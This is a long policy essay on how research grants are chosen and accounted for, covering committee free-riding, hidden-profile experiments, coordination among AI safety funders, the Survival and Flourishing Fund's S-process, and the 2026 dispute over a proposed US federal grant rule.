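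Suppose a committee of seven is considering a proposal with a serious flaw. A careful reading takes an hour and a half and gives the reader a 50% chance of noticing the flaw. Each member would give up eight hours to guarantee that the committee catches it. The first reader raises the chance from zero to 50%, which is worth four hours to that reader. A second raises it to 75%, worth two hours. A third would raise it only to 87.5%, worth one hour, which is less than the reading takes. So two members read the proposal and five rely on them. But the third reading would have been worth an hour to each of the seven members, or seven hours in all. If the benefit to all seven is counted, five members should read the proposal, and the committee would then catch the flaw 97% of the time.

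Adding committee members doesn't get more people to read each proposal, because a potential third reader has the same incentive to leave the reading to others in a committee of twenty. *Appointed learning for the common good* (2022) models this kind of free-riding and concludes that the best committee is small but always has more than one member.

Funders usually respond by assigning each proposal to particular members. *The peer review process for awarding funds to international science research consortia* describes a panel that divided 26 applications by expertise, so that three members scored each one. Outside specialists then reviewed the 15 shortlisted applications, and three members led the discussion of each. This gives every proposal some readers, but the other members need not read it closely. In *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*,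 92% of the reviewers surveyed felt that discussions involved reviewer participation, but one remarked that "non-assigned reviewers rarely ask questions or comment." On a panel of fifteen with three assigned reviewers, the other twelve may be voting on the basis of the discussion alone.

A funder can also discourage careless reading. *A Capture Theory of Committees* proposes that members who vote for a project should have to justify the vote, for example by writing an expert report. This is mainly meant to prevent bribery, but such a report would also be hard to write without reading the proposal. In *Information Acquisition and Transparency in Committees*, Gersbach and Hahn found in a theoretical model that transparency makes members work harder but generally leaves them worse off. Busy experts might therefore refuse to serve on a committee that publishes how each member voted.

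### Why groups discuss what everyone knows

A member's careful reading helps the committee only if the member shares what he or she found. Psychologists study this with a puzzle called a hidden profile. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example in which candidate A has six merits and three faults, while candidate B has three merits and six faults. Each of three judges knows all of A's faults but only two of its merits, and all of B's merits but only two of its faults, so B looks better to each of them. If they vote immediately, B wins unanimously. They can discover the mistake only by sharing what each of them alone knows.

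Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether groups pool information that is divided among their members. Students read descriptions of three invented candidates for student president, then met in groups of four to choose one. The best candidate had eight good points and four bad ones, while each rival had four of each. In 18 groups, every member read all the information, and 83% of these groups chose the best candidate. In another 38 groups, each member saw all four of the best candidate's bad points but only two of the good ones. The members of each group still had all eight good points between them, but only 18% of these groups chose the best candidate.

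Discussion did little to correct the students' first impressions. In one version of the experiment, the descriptions students received all favoured the same weaker candidate, whom 61% preferred before the discussion and 75% preferred afterwards. Seven of the 38 groups chose the best candidate, and each included at least two members who had preferred that candidate beforehand.

Part of the explanation is probability. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four will come up 76% of the time and a fact known to only one will come up 30% of the time. Stasser and Titus also argued that people tend to recall and mention facts that support what they already prefer.

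Later experiments mostly agree. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that Lu and colleagues combined 65 of them and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were split among members. It also notes that larger groups tend to talk for longer without necessarily bringing out more of what only one member knows. In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998) gave three-person teams of physicians two invented cases, and the teams raised facts known to all three doctors earlier and more often than facts known to only one. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of the decision depended on how much unshared information the groups discussed, but not on how much shared information.

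A committee dividing money between AI safety agendas could easily face a hidden profile, where members can identify the best choice only by pooling what each knows privately. Every member will have read the same well-known papers on interpretability. One may also know that a popular method failed on larger models, another that a key proof has a gap, and an official that a second agency is about to fund the same work. They will probably spend the meeting discussing the papers. If the member who knows about the failed method works for an AI company, confidentiality may prevent them from mentioning it, and no discussion technique can fix that. However, psychologists create hidden profiles deliberately for experiments, and nobody knows how often real committees face them. When members' private information supports the same decision as the shared information, a committee that ignores it loses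 little.

### Delphi and other structured methods

The Delphi method, which Saeri and colleagues used for their survey of AI risks, replaces meetings with rounds of anonymous written responses. The RAND Corporation developed it in the 1950s. No one has to contradict a senior colleague in public, and a fact known to only one person reaches the others if that person writes it down.

*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments on the Delphi method. Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. They did better than a plain average of individual answers in twelve studies and worse in two, with two ties. But Delphi was not consistently better than other structured procedures, and many of the studies asked students questions with known answers. Nobody can yet answer the questions in the AI risk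 survey, so its results can show whether the experts came closer to agreement but not whether their answers became more accurate.

Sharing all the facts may not help committee members who have already formed a preference. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information, then a written record of a discussion that included all the information. Hardly any of them identified the best option. People seem to judge new facts by whether they fit the choice they have already made. If so, a committee should collect the facts before asking anyone for a score, whereas most panels ask for scores first.

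Another method is to make one member argue against the favoured option. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which matters on a standing committee whose members must work together for years. The way a chair describes the task may also help. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Stasser and Stewart gave groups a murder mystery and told some of them that the clues were sufficient to identify the culprit. Groups that think a right answer exists may search harder for it. A chair can honestly tell a committee that a right answer exists for narrow questions, such as whether anyone has already tried a proposed method, but not for a choice between agendas.

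### Who looks after the portfolio

Even well-informed panels usually judge proposals one at a time, which can lead a funder to choose a worse combination. Suppose a funder can afford two of three proposals. Two rest on the same idea for detecting deception in AI systems, which has a 30% chance of being right, and the third rests on an unrelated idea with a 20% chance. Reviewers who score each proposal accurately but separately will rank the two similar ones highest. If the second of these adds nothing to the first, funding both gives a 30% chance of success. Funding one of them and the third gives a 44% chance (1 − 0.7 × 0.8).

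In portfolio-level review, someone looks at all the good proposals together, sorted by agenda, and decides which set would be best. A selection board can do this if it sees more than a ranked list with a cutoff. It can replace the weakest of several similar proposals with the strongest proposal from an agenda that would otherwise get nothing, and record why. The funder loses little by departing from the ranking near the cutoff, because scores there carry little information. However, board members may use "balance" as an excuse to fund a favourite.

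The case for portfolio-level review relies on arithmetic like this because portfolio-level review would be very hard to test. A trial would have to compare whole portfolios, and a funder produces only one in each round, whereas a trial of scoring methods can compare hundreds of grants.

### Three funders and three agendas

The same arithmetic applies to a field with several funders. Suppose three funders have £10 million each to spend on three agendas with weights of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and that, as in the earlier budget example, an agenda's value is its weight times the square root of the money spent on it.

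| Money for each agenda, in order of weight (£ million) | Total value |
|---|---|
| 30, 0, 0 | 5.5 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 7.0 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 7.6 |
| 15, 9.6, 5.4 | 7.7 |

If all three funders back the top agenda, they waste half their money, because £15 million divided in the best proportions would achieve the same value of 5.5. If each funds a different agenda, they achieve nearly as much as a perfect planner could.

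Funders who know one another's plans and care only about the total benefit will spread out without being asked. Once one funder has put £10 million into the top agenda, another £10 million adds 1.3 units of benefit there and 2.5 in the second agenda, so the next funder chooses the second. The last funder can then add 1.3 in the top agenda, 1.0 in the second or 1.9 in the third, and chooses the third. The loss must therefore arise because funders care about something besides the total benefit or don't know one another's plans.

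One source of the problem is that funders may not know what the others are doing, so each may conclude that the top agenda is the best use of its £10 million. If each instead divided its money among all three agendas in the ideal proportions (£5 million, £3.2 million and £1.8 million), the total would reach 7.7 without any communication between them. But every agenda needs its own specialist staff and reviewers, and many funders are too small to run three programmes.

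Funders' desire for credit causes a different loss, which better information won't fix. If an agenda's backers share credit for its results in proportion to their money, two funders in the top agenda get 2.2 each. Neither would move to the empty third agenda, where a lone funder would get only 1.9, so the third agenda goes unfunded and the total is 7.0. If every backer can claim the whole success, as sponsors often do in press releases, all three will choose the top agenda and the total falls to 5.5.

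### Overlaps and gaps since 2025

Nobody appears to have published a tally of public AI safety grants by agenda, so estimating overlap among governments requires comparing their programmes. The clearest case of overlap is mathematical guarantees. ARIA committed £59 million to them in Britain, DARPA started its own programme in February 2026, and the Alignment Project also invited theoretical work. Some of this may be useful duplication, since teams with different methods can check one another, but several public funders are backing the agenda while experts disagree sharply about whether it will work.

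Societal resilience seems to receive less funding. AISI's 20 systemic safety grants cost at most £4 million, and no larger round seems to have followed. The gap is probably smaller than it appears, because research councils fund work on hospital safety or power grids without labelling it AI safety.

Funding gaps can also open over time. NSF archived its 2023 safety call, and AISI promised a second round of the Alignment Project for summer 2026 but later said it was unlikely to run one that year. Neither agency has said whether it considered the other's plans. Canada and Australia coordinated by putting money into the Alignment Project instead of each starting a separate alignment fund.

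### Pooled funds, databases and agreements

A pooled fund such as the Alignment Project removes funders' ignorance of one another's plans for the money in the pool. Applicants write one proposal instead of a dozen, and the partners can see every candidate before anyone pays. A shared announcement also weakens the incentive to crowd into the fashionable agenda. However, the partners must also accept one list of priorities and one initial screening, so a team that AISI's staff rejected in September 2025 lost its chance with every partner in that round.

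Published grant databases leave each funder free to choose what it supports. UKRI and NIH already run searchable ones, but these record past awards, and funders need to know about future ones. The Alignment Project published its priorities in July 2025 and its awards the following February, so a funder that waited for the awards would have planned its own programme seven months late. A list of forthcoming calls, with a rough budget for each agenda, would help more. It would not deter a funder that knows an agenda is crowded but still wants to be seen funding it.

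Funders can also agree to divide the work, with one taking evaluation and another resilience. This deals with credit better than a database does, because each funder can claim the successes of its own agenda. But the agreement lasts only as long as the governments behind it. If other countries had left safety research on learning systems to NSF in 2023, that research would have lost its main funder when NSF let the call lapse.

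### How the S-process works

The most elaborate attempt to solve both kinds of coordination problem comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* credits the method to Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka. The S stands for "simulation". Evaluators, called recommenders, enter their judgements into an app that works out who would fund what.

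1. Each recommender draws a curve for every application, showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. In the 2021 round, recommenders set three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bends in between.
2. The recommenders meet several times, argue and revise their curves. The app points out where they disagree most, so they can spend the time on those applications.
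3. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing the value of letting each one direct the next dollar. These determine each recommender's budget.
4. The app simulates the spending. In 2021 the simulated recommenders took turns, each giving $1,000 to whichever application stood highest on that recommender's own curves, counting what the others had already given.
5. The funder looks at the result, may change it, and makes the grants.

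The following example has two recommenders, each directing $300,000, and straight curves that fall to zero at the amount shown.

| Application | Value of first dollar to Ana | Value of first dollar to Ben | More money useless beyond | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| B | 6 | 0 | $300,000 | $50,000 |
| C | 0 | 9 | $450,000 | $300,000 |

Ana gives only to A until it has $200,000. The next dollar for A is then worth 6 to her, the same as the first dollar for B, so she splits her last $100,000 equally between them. Ben gives everything to C. If the app had averaged the two sets of curves instead, A would have received about $330,000, B $60,000 and C $210,000. The turn-taking helps C, which Ben loves and Ana thinks worthless. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) intends this effect. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that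 the system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and that the grants do not represent the group's average opinion.

Since 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has included a simulated recommender that uses the recommenders' average, so broadly popular projects get some money that way. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in grants recommended by twelve people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $1.6 million, nearly all of it through the three recommenders on a track concerned with freedom, while the research group FAR AI got most of its $919,000 from the simulated average.

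The S-process has clear strengths as a remedy for the failures inside committees. Every recommender has to think about a whole portfolio, and those who read carefully direct money, so they have less incentive to leave the reading to others. The curves also record how much an extra dollar would achieve, which a single score can't.

However, the method rewards applicants for claiming they could spend more. If A persuaded Ana that it could use $1 million, A's curve would fall half as fast, and she would give A all $300,000 and B nothing. Recommenders can also gain by holding back, because if two of them like the same project, each would prefer the other to pay for it. The pseudonymous commenter Larks notes that an evaluator's favourites may all be funded by someone else first, but still thinks evaluators have less reason to be dishonest than they would in other systems.

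One enthusiastic recommender can also get a project funded that others think is harmful. In 2024, two recommenders publicly disowned a $119,000 grant to the Charter Cities Institute, but it went on the list anyway, marked with two asterisks. A funder would want a stronger safeguard than public dissent for research that could help attackers.

The designers meant the process to serve several funders, each drawing curves for the same recommenders. In the three-funder example, the app would show each funder how little another £10 million would add to the top agenda. The 2021 round had three funders, according to a summary of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement*. But Tallinn was the only funder in the 2024 and 2025 rounds, so SFF has lately used the process mostly to coordinate recommenders.

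*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports a simulation by Survival and Flourishing Fund staff of where another $5 million or $15 million would have gone. METR, which tests advanced AI models, would have received $220,000 of the smaller sum and $1.21 million of the larger. Unlike an ordinary list of winners, these results show outside donors which groups could use little more money and which could use much more. A government could publish the same information after any grant round if its panel members drew curves showing the value of additional funding to each applicant instead of giving scores. It would not have to give individual members a budget.

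### The case for keeping funders apart

Coordination depends on the coordinators having the right weights. Suppose a pooled fund gives three agendas weights of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, but the true weights are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. If the fund put all £30 million into the agenda it rated highest, the value would be 3.3. If it divided the money in the proportions it thought best, the value would be 7.1. Three funders each spending £10 million on a different agenda would achieve 7.6. Pooling is dangerous mainly when the fund concentrates its money, which is likely when committee members have persuaded one another to agree.

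Separate funders avoid this only if they also rely on different advisers, as in the earlier example of five funders. Having several independent funders also protects researchers, because a group with only one has to close if that funder loses interest. SFF tries to reduce this risk with matching pledges, under which Tallinn gives money only if other donors contribute. In 2025 these made up $9.7 million of the $34.33 million, and applicants who accepted them got a boost in the simulation. The pledges' stated aims include a more diverse set of funders and less dependence on any one of them.

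*The case for independent AI safety funding*, an essay from a grant-maker that supports researchers outside AI companies, gives several reasons for funding that is independent of those companies. It argues that companies have reason to play down risks and to prefer solutions that help them commercially, and that outside researchers may be more willing to say that a company is acting irresponsibly. It adds that universities and non-profits train newcomers, while companies mostly fund established people. The essay also argues that companies favour research that suits their strengths, such as supervising large models and testing for dangerous abilities. It says the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, for example, concentrated on red-teaming and dangerous-capability tests. It lists interpretability on small models, resistance to deliberately misleading inputs,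 and alignment theory as areas that companies largely neglect.

The grant-maker has an interest in this conclusion, and the essay predates 2025. Its weakest step is the inference that neglected research is valuable. Companies may avoid alignment theory because it doesn't suit them or because they think it won't work, and the second reason would give other funders cause for caution. In the 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues, specialists also ranked testing and monitoring near the top and the theory of how networks learn at the bottom. The survey doesn't settle the matter, since few people rated each area and some may share the companies' outlook.

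Some companies have also funded work outside their usual preferences. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic joined the Alignment Project, whose priorities included much theoretical work. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said in the UK government's announcement that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches." A company that sincerely believes this can still withdraw when a result embarrasses it, so a public funder is safer if its programme could continue without the company's contribution.

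Funders can share their spending plans and still judge research agendas independently. AISI, ARIA, CIFAR and NSF could each keep their own advisers and publish how much they intend to spend on each agenda before opening a call for proposals. A funder that thought the others were wrong about interpretability could then act on its own view, knowing how much the others planned to spend on that agenda.

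## Who answers for funding decisions

Funders that act on their own view of a research agenda will sometimes be wrong, and taxpayers bear the cost. Accountability means different things to the people who can demand an explanation, such as an auditor, a rejected applicant or a legislator.

An auditor checks whether officials followed the rules, for example whether a reviewer with a tie to an applicant stood aside. Rejected applicants want reasons, above all why another proposal was chosen over theirs. Legislators may want evidence that the research made AI systems safer. A funder can meet one of these demands and fail the others. An agency could follow every procedure and send each applicant detailed comments, yet fund nothing useful for ten years. A programme director could back an excellent project on a hunch that nobody could explain afterwards.

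Outsiders can check an AI safety funder's procedures much more easily than its results, so officials get into trouble for breaking a rule but rarely for missing a good proposal.

### How advice blurs responsibility

Advisory committees add knowledge but make it harder to work out whom to question about a decision. The Alignment Project turned down 41 shortlisted teams. If one of them asked why, AISI's staff could say that a panel had assessed the proposal, a panel member could say that the panel only made recommendations, and the selection board could say that it had relied on the panel's expertise and had a limited budget. All of these answers could be true, and the team would still not know why it lost. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty "the problem of many hands".

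Advisory committees blur responsibility for both rules and results. The funder writes the conflict-of-interest policy but depends on members to declare their interests, so each can blame the other for a lapse. If a project fails, the funding official can say the experts recommended it, and the experts can say they only reviewed the plan.

A funder can fix much of this while keeping its advisers. It can have one named official make the decision, the committee put its advice in writing, and the official record a reason for any departure from it. Outsiders can then judge the committee by its advice and the official by how he or she used it. If the official funds a project the committee rated poorly, the committee doesn't have to answer for the result.

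### What the two UK rounds disclosed

AISI was fairly open about its rules and its winners, so anyone with the list of 20 systemic grants can confirm that each includes a British organisation. But outsiders can't confirm that reviewers with conflicts of interest stood aside, because AISI has not published reviewers' declarations of interest or, for the Alignment Project, their names.

AISI explained its decisions in much less detail. The roughly 700 teams that missed the Alignment Project's shortlist got no individual feedback, so they never learned whether they had failed on relevance, feasibility or something else. Staff had to assess each criterion anyway, and sending every team a form with the failed criteria ticked would have taken about 23 hours, at two minutes each. Writing a short paragraph for each of the 41 rejected finalists would have taken about 20 more, at half an hour each.

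Longer feedback could mislead applicants, because reviewers score good proposals so inconsistently that a proposal's exact rank, such as 61st, is mostly due to chance. For teams near the cutoff, an honest explanation might be that their proposal was good enough to fund but the money ran out.

Almost nothing has been published yet about the results of these grants. The systemic grants funded up to a year's work, and AISI had chosen the recipients by the summer of 2025, so most of the projects should have finished. AISI appears not to have published an evaluation of them. It announced the Alignment Project's grants only in February 2026, so it is too early to judge those. AISI should eventually learn a good deal about them from the teams' reports.

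MPs could ask for a fuller account of funding decisions, since the most senior civil servant in a British department normally answers to them in person for whether spending was lawful and good value. But a £27 million programme is unlikely to get its own hearing. Applicants can also take a public body to court, where judges consider whether the process was lawful and fair but don't reassess the proposal.

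Freedom of information law covers AISI because it is part of a ministry, so anyone can request anonymous scores, though officials may refuse. Parliament exempted ARIA when it created the agency, to spare its small staff the paperwork. Outsiders therefore have fewer ways to learn why ARIA put £59 million into one programme than why AISI made 60 much smaller grants.

### Laws and codes for advisers

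Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, when agencies were taking advice from hundreds of committees that the public knew little about. The Act covers most groups that an agency sets up for collective advice, if at least one member is not a federal employee. The agency must file a charter that states the committee's purpose and renew it every two years. It must also balance the members' points of view, announce meetings in advance, and normally let the public attend and read the committee's papers.

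The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers grant panels, so NIH study sections and NSF review panels meet under charters. But an agency may close a meeting that would reveal confidential ideas or personal information, and a discussion of grant proposals nearly always would. Outsiders can look up the members of an NIH study section, but they can't hear them compare applicants. Courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce the Act's requirement that committees have balanced membership.

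The Federal Advisory Committee Act would not cover several arrangements for funding AI safety research. Experts who send in separate written reviews and never meet don't count as a committee, and neither does a panel of federal employees. A committee that TRAILS, the university consortium, set up to divide its federal money would probably not count either, because no agency created or controls it. When an agency lets someone else choose what to fund, the public can lose its right to information about the advisers.

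Under the Act, committees advise the federal officials who make the decisions, unless another law provides otherwise. Peer review was therefore advisory long before President Trump addressed it.

The British government first issued a code of practice for scientific advisory committees in 2001 and has revised it since. Under this guidance, which is not law, committees should publish their minutes and their members' interests and be open about uncertainty and disagreement. The code is meant for committees that advise ministers on subjects such as food safety or drugs, and it doesn't appear to cover panels that score proposals for a single funding round. The Alignment Project's seven expert advisers are a closer fit because they advise a government body on the direction of research, but AISI appears to have published neither minutes nor a register of interests for them.

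### From the 2025 order to the 2026 proposal

A major current dispute about accountability for grants is over a US regulation, and began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 7 August 2025. According to Scientific American's *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final approval* (2026), many people saw the order as a response to court rulings that the administration had illegally cancelled thousands of grants.

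Before the executive order, career experts and peer reviewers oversaw awards and judged them on merit, impact and the purpose Congress had set, according to Arnold & Porter's *Executive Branch Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025). The order gave oversight to political appointees, made agency priorities and "the national interest" the test for awards, and made peer review advisory only.

On 29 May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed to turn the order into binding regulation. About 40 agencies joined the proposal, including NSF and the departments that contain DARPA and CAISI. According to Faegre Drinker's *OMB Proposes Extensive Reformation of Federal Grant Regulations* (2026), senior appointees would review every discretionary grant, meaning any grant that an agency awards by choice rather than by a formula in law. They would have to check that each award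 would "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities", using their own judgement, and could not "routinely defer" to anyone else's recommendation.

That last requirement would have more effect than the word "advisory". Officials are now allowed to follow a panel's ranking almost every time, as NIH institutes did in the years Li studied. Under the proposal, an appointee who did so would be breaking the rule.

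Agencies could cancel a discretionary grant whenever they decided that doing so was in their interest, even if the researchers had done nothing wrong. They would have to give only a brief summary of the reason, and they would have to hear objections or appeals only if they had cancelled the grant for noncompliance.

Other provisions would affect AI safety research directly. Federal money could not support studies of disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another. Testing whether a lending algorithm disadvantages Black applicants is much the same kind of study. Researchers would need the agency head's approval to use grant money for joint work with partners in China, which would make it harder to pursue the Singapore Consensus's "areas of mutual interest". They would also need permission to spend it on publishing their results, so outsiders might find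 it harder to learn what a grant had achieved.

### The reasons for it

The Office of Management and Budget's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) gives accountability as a main purpose. It argues that oversight has not kept up with the enormous growth in federal grants, and that between 2021 and 2024 agencies used grants to promote a "woke" agenda that most Americans did not share. Its main evidence about research is a 2024 Senate committee report on NSF. In a sample of more than 3,000 grants, the report classed over a tenth, worth more than $2 billion, as questionable projects that promoted diversity policies or "neo-Marxist" ideas. By the report's count, the share of NSF's new grants with such a focus rose from 0.29% in 2021 to 27% by 2024.

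People will disagree about that classification, but even if it is right, it shows that NSF's priorities changed, not that its grants produced worse science. It is therefore stronger support for letting voters' representatives control priorities than for having them judge each grant application. The proposal does address concerns about results by requiring grants to have benchmarks for measuring progress.

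Jonathan Butcher of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told Roll Call (*Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules*, 2026) that peer review was "deeply in need of reform" and that making it consistent with the administration's priorities was valid. Supporters also want a visible official whom voters can blame. *Science for the People* makes this argument at length.

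The proposal to have appointees review awards may not give voters an official they can hold accountable, because appointees could pass the review to a designee. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 awards a year and an appointee spends 15 minutes on each. The reviews would take 2,500 hours a year, more than a full-time job. The appointee would have to skim or hand the work to people whose names voters would not know.

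### The objections

The Institute for Progress and the Niskanen Center (2026), two think tanks that study how government works, sent OMB a joint comment that accepts its aims but opposes its method. They argue that appointees oversee far more scientific fields than anyone could know in depth. Without time to master the proposals or permission to defer to people who have, appointees would overrule experts more or less arbitrarily.

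The think tanks also estimate the cost of delay. If reviews held up $50 billion of research grants by six weeks, the delay alone would cost about $185 million at a discount rate of 3% a year. Late awards can also miss the start of the academic year, when professors recruit students. NSF made fewer awards in 2026 and made them later. The think tanks attribute part of this to political review under the 2025 order, but accept that staff cuts and a government shutdown contributed.

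Easy cancellation also has drawbacks. Suppose an agency pays a three-year grant in equal annual installments, with a 20% chance of cancelling it before the second year and, if it continues, the same chance before the third. The grant has a 64% chance of reaching the end, and the agency spends 81% of the money on average. If the useful result comes only at the end, the agency spends 27% more per finished project than it would without cancellations. Teams would also have reason to avoid long projects, or to spend quickly before an election.

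Others object that OMB lacks the authority. According to National Law Review's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* (2026), the government has historically treated OMB's grant requirements as guidance because nobody had interpreted OMB's legal powers as allowing it to bind grant recipients directly. COGR, which represents research institutions, argued that Congress gave agencies the power to make grants and that the law requires some of them to use peer review.

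### How many people commented

Before a US agency can issue a final rule, it must invite comments and respond to the substantive arguments in them. Reports of the number of comments on this proposal range from about 50,000 to nearly 500,000. Most of the difference arises because some counts were made later than others, or included only the comments the government had posted online, not all those it had received.

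*Proposed Grantmaking Reforms Prompt Huge, Negative Response* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that OMB's proposed rule had received 496,769 public comments when the comment period closed on 13 July. Four days earlier, Eos' *Proposed OMB Rule Change Approaches 100,000 Public Comments* had reported more than 98,900. COSSA's *Scientific Community Responds in Force to OMB Proposed Rule* gives over 340,000, which also looks like a count from before the last comments were in. The government had posted only about 54,000 comments by 17 July. In November, Inside Higher Ed gave "at least 164,000", which is probably the number posted by then.

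In *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) used a language model to classify roughly the first 51,000 posted comments and found that 94% opposed the rule and 6% supported it. McKenzie reports that an analysis by the news outlet STAT and university researchers found about 95% against and 1% for. Form letters may explain the difference in support. About 2,500 of the 2,900 supportive comments in Marcum and Haddad's set came from a single campaign, and without them support would be about 1%.

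Both analyses covered around a tenth of the comments, and people who write to the government about grant rules are not a representative sample of the public. But comments aren't votes, and OMB could adopt the proposal even if every comment opposed it, as long as it answered the arguments. A court could later review those answers. The comment process gave critics a chance to object to the rule, which would deny many researchers a chance to object when an agency cancelled their grants.

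### Congress, NSF and the other agencies

OMB aimed to have the rule in force by 1 October 2026, but Section 157 of a stopgap spending law bars it from issuing or finalising the rule, or a substantially similar one, through 11 December. According to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026), the Senate passed the bill by 90 votes to 6, the House adopted it by 370 to 48, and President Trump signed it on 2 September.

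Later that month, reports emerged that the White House was considering an executive order to let the heads of OMB and NIH block individual NIH grants. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, objected that this would go against the intent of the law. According to the law firm Akin, the White House was reportedly backing away from the idea within days.

Other agencies had begun to write similar rules. NSF proposed changes to its grant guide that would have made it easier to cancel awards, and received more than 3,200 comments. Many commenters asked it to wait for OMB. In late October NSF removed the provisions tied to OMB's proposal and said it would consider related changes once OMB had issued final regulations (Knott 2026, *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules*).

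FASEB (2026), a federation of biology societies, welcomed the retreat but pointed out that NSF still had wide power to end grants. The revised guide no longer lists "changes in priorities" as a ground for cancelling a grant. But it refers to the government-wide regulations without specifying a version, so if OMB finalised its rule, the new grounds could apply to NSF grants automatically. NSF could also suspend or end a grant immediately to protect "the interest of the government", a phrase it has not defined. A researcher could appeal, and the staff who made the decision would not review it, but NSF's own Chief Science Officer would make the final ruling.

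In a letter to Congress reported by Inside Higher Ed, more than 100 organisations complained that NASA and the departments of Agriculture, Energy, and Housing and Urban Development have also tried to put parts of the rule into their grant policies, and that the Education Department has proposed regulations that mirror it. They argue that the agencies are getting round the law. However, Section 157 names OMB, and it is unclear whether it binds other agencies. *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, a campaign page from the biologists' association AIBS, asks Congress to make clear that it does.

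In early December, the block on OMB's rule had only days left. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported on 3 December that OMB had asked Congress to prepare another stopgap spending bill, lasting until 31 March, but did not report whether the bill would include the block. Democrats take control of Congress in January. According to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), Rosa DeLauro, who is in line to chair the House Appropriations Committee, insists that any final spending deal stop the rule. If the block lapses first, OMB could finalise the rule, though it would still have to answer the public comments and would probably face a lawsuit.

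### The think tanks' alternative

The Institute for Progress and the Niskanen Center would have appointees set research goals and ways to measure them, then check that each agency's calls for proposals matched. Career executives and programme staff, who understand the proposals, would judge how well each one served the goals. Appointees would look more closely at the few areas the administration cared about most. The think tanks also asked OMB to compare reviewing every grant with auditing a selection afterwards.

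They accept that peer review is biased against novelty and that some agencies have relied on it too heavily. They want expert staff to correct the review panels, as programme managers already do when they balance a portfolio.

This arrangement makes responsibility clearer. The appointee who set the goals would have to explain any underspending on testing models for dangerous abilities, while the staff would be responsible if the agency funded poor tests. Supporters of the rule could reply that presidents could already set priorities before 2025, and that career staff who disliked a priority could interpret it loosely. An audit would catch some of these loose interpretations, but only after the agency had made the grants.

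### What outsiders can learn, contest and reverse

| Arrangement | What outsiders can learn | What applicants can contest | How a decision can be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH panels before the 2025 order | Members' names and winning projects; applicants see their own reviews | Bias or factual error in a review | New review, or a revised application |
| AISI's Alignment Project | Criteria, winners and totals | Very little, without feedback | Resubmission, if another round opens |
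| ARIA programme directors | The programme's thesis and the winners | The thesis, before the call | The director can stop or redirect a project |
| Proposed US rule | The president's priorities and the winners | Cancellation for noncompliance; otherwise a lawsuit | The agency can cancel at any time |
| The think tanks' alternative | Goals, measures and winners | Goals through Congress; reviews as under NIH panels | New goals for the next call; cancellation for cause |

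The proposed rule makes decisions easiest to reverse, but only for the government. A new administration could end its predecessor's grants within weeks, while a researcher who thought a cancellation unjust would have to pay for a lawsuit. NIH's older system gave applicants more they could use to challenge a decision, although disagreeing with the reviewers' scientific opinion was not enough to win an appeal.

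Formal rights also matter less if officials influence decisions informally. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* describes messages that the legal group Democracy Forward obtained through freedom of information requests. In May 2025 Zachary Terrell, who worked with the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting office, wrote from an NSF account: "WH just sent me a list of misinformation related grants that should be terminated." Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told Congress that the White House was not involved in which proposals NSF funded. The White House says there is no contradiction because Kratsios was speaking for his own office. Outsiders learned of the list only through a records request, and officials had blacked out its contents.

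Officials can also change a project without rejecting it. UA.News' *US scientist removes cash payments from HIV study*, which summarises a Guardian report, cites an analysis by the group Grant Witness. It found altered titles, summaries or public health statements in 0.4% of NIH grant renewals in 2023 and 8.6% in 2025, or more than 3,400 grants. One researcher said NIH staff had asked for some of the changes orally. NIH says experts evaluated every revised grant. Most funders mainly publish a list of winners, which would show nothing unusual about these projects.

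### What would show that one method chooses better

The think tanks argue that peer review is far better than non-expert judgement, and cite Li and Agha's study of NIH scores and Li's study of reviewers' expertise. Neither study compared experts with political appointees. The evidence on scores suggests that the harm would depend on which proposals appointees chose. If they chose among the top fifth according to the president's priorities, the research might be about as productive as before, since Fang and colleagues found that scores within that group predict very little. If they funded proposals that reviewers thought weak, the loss would probably be much larger.

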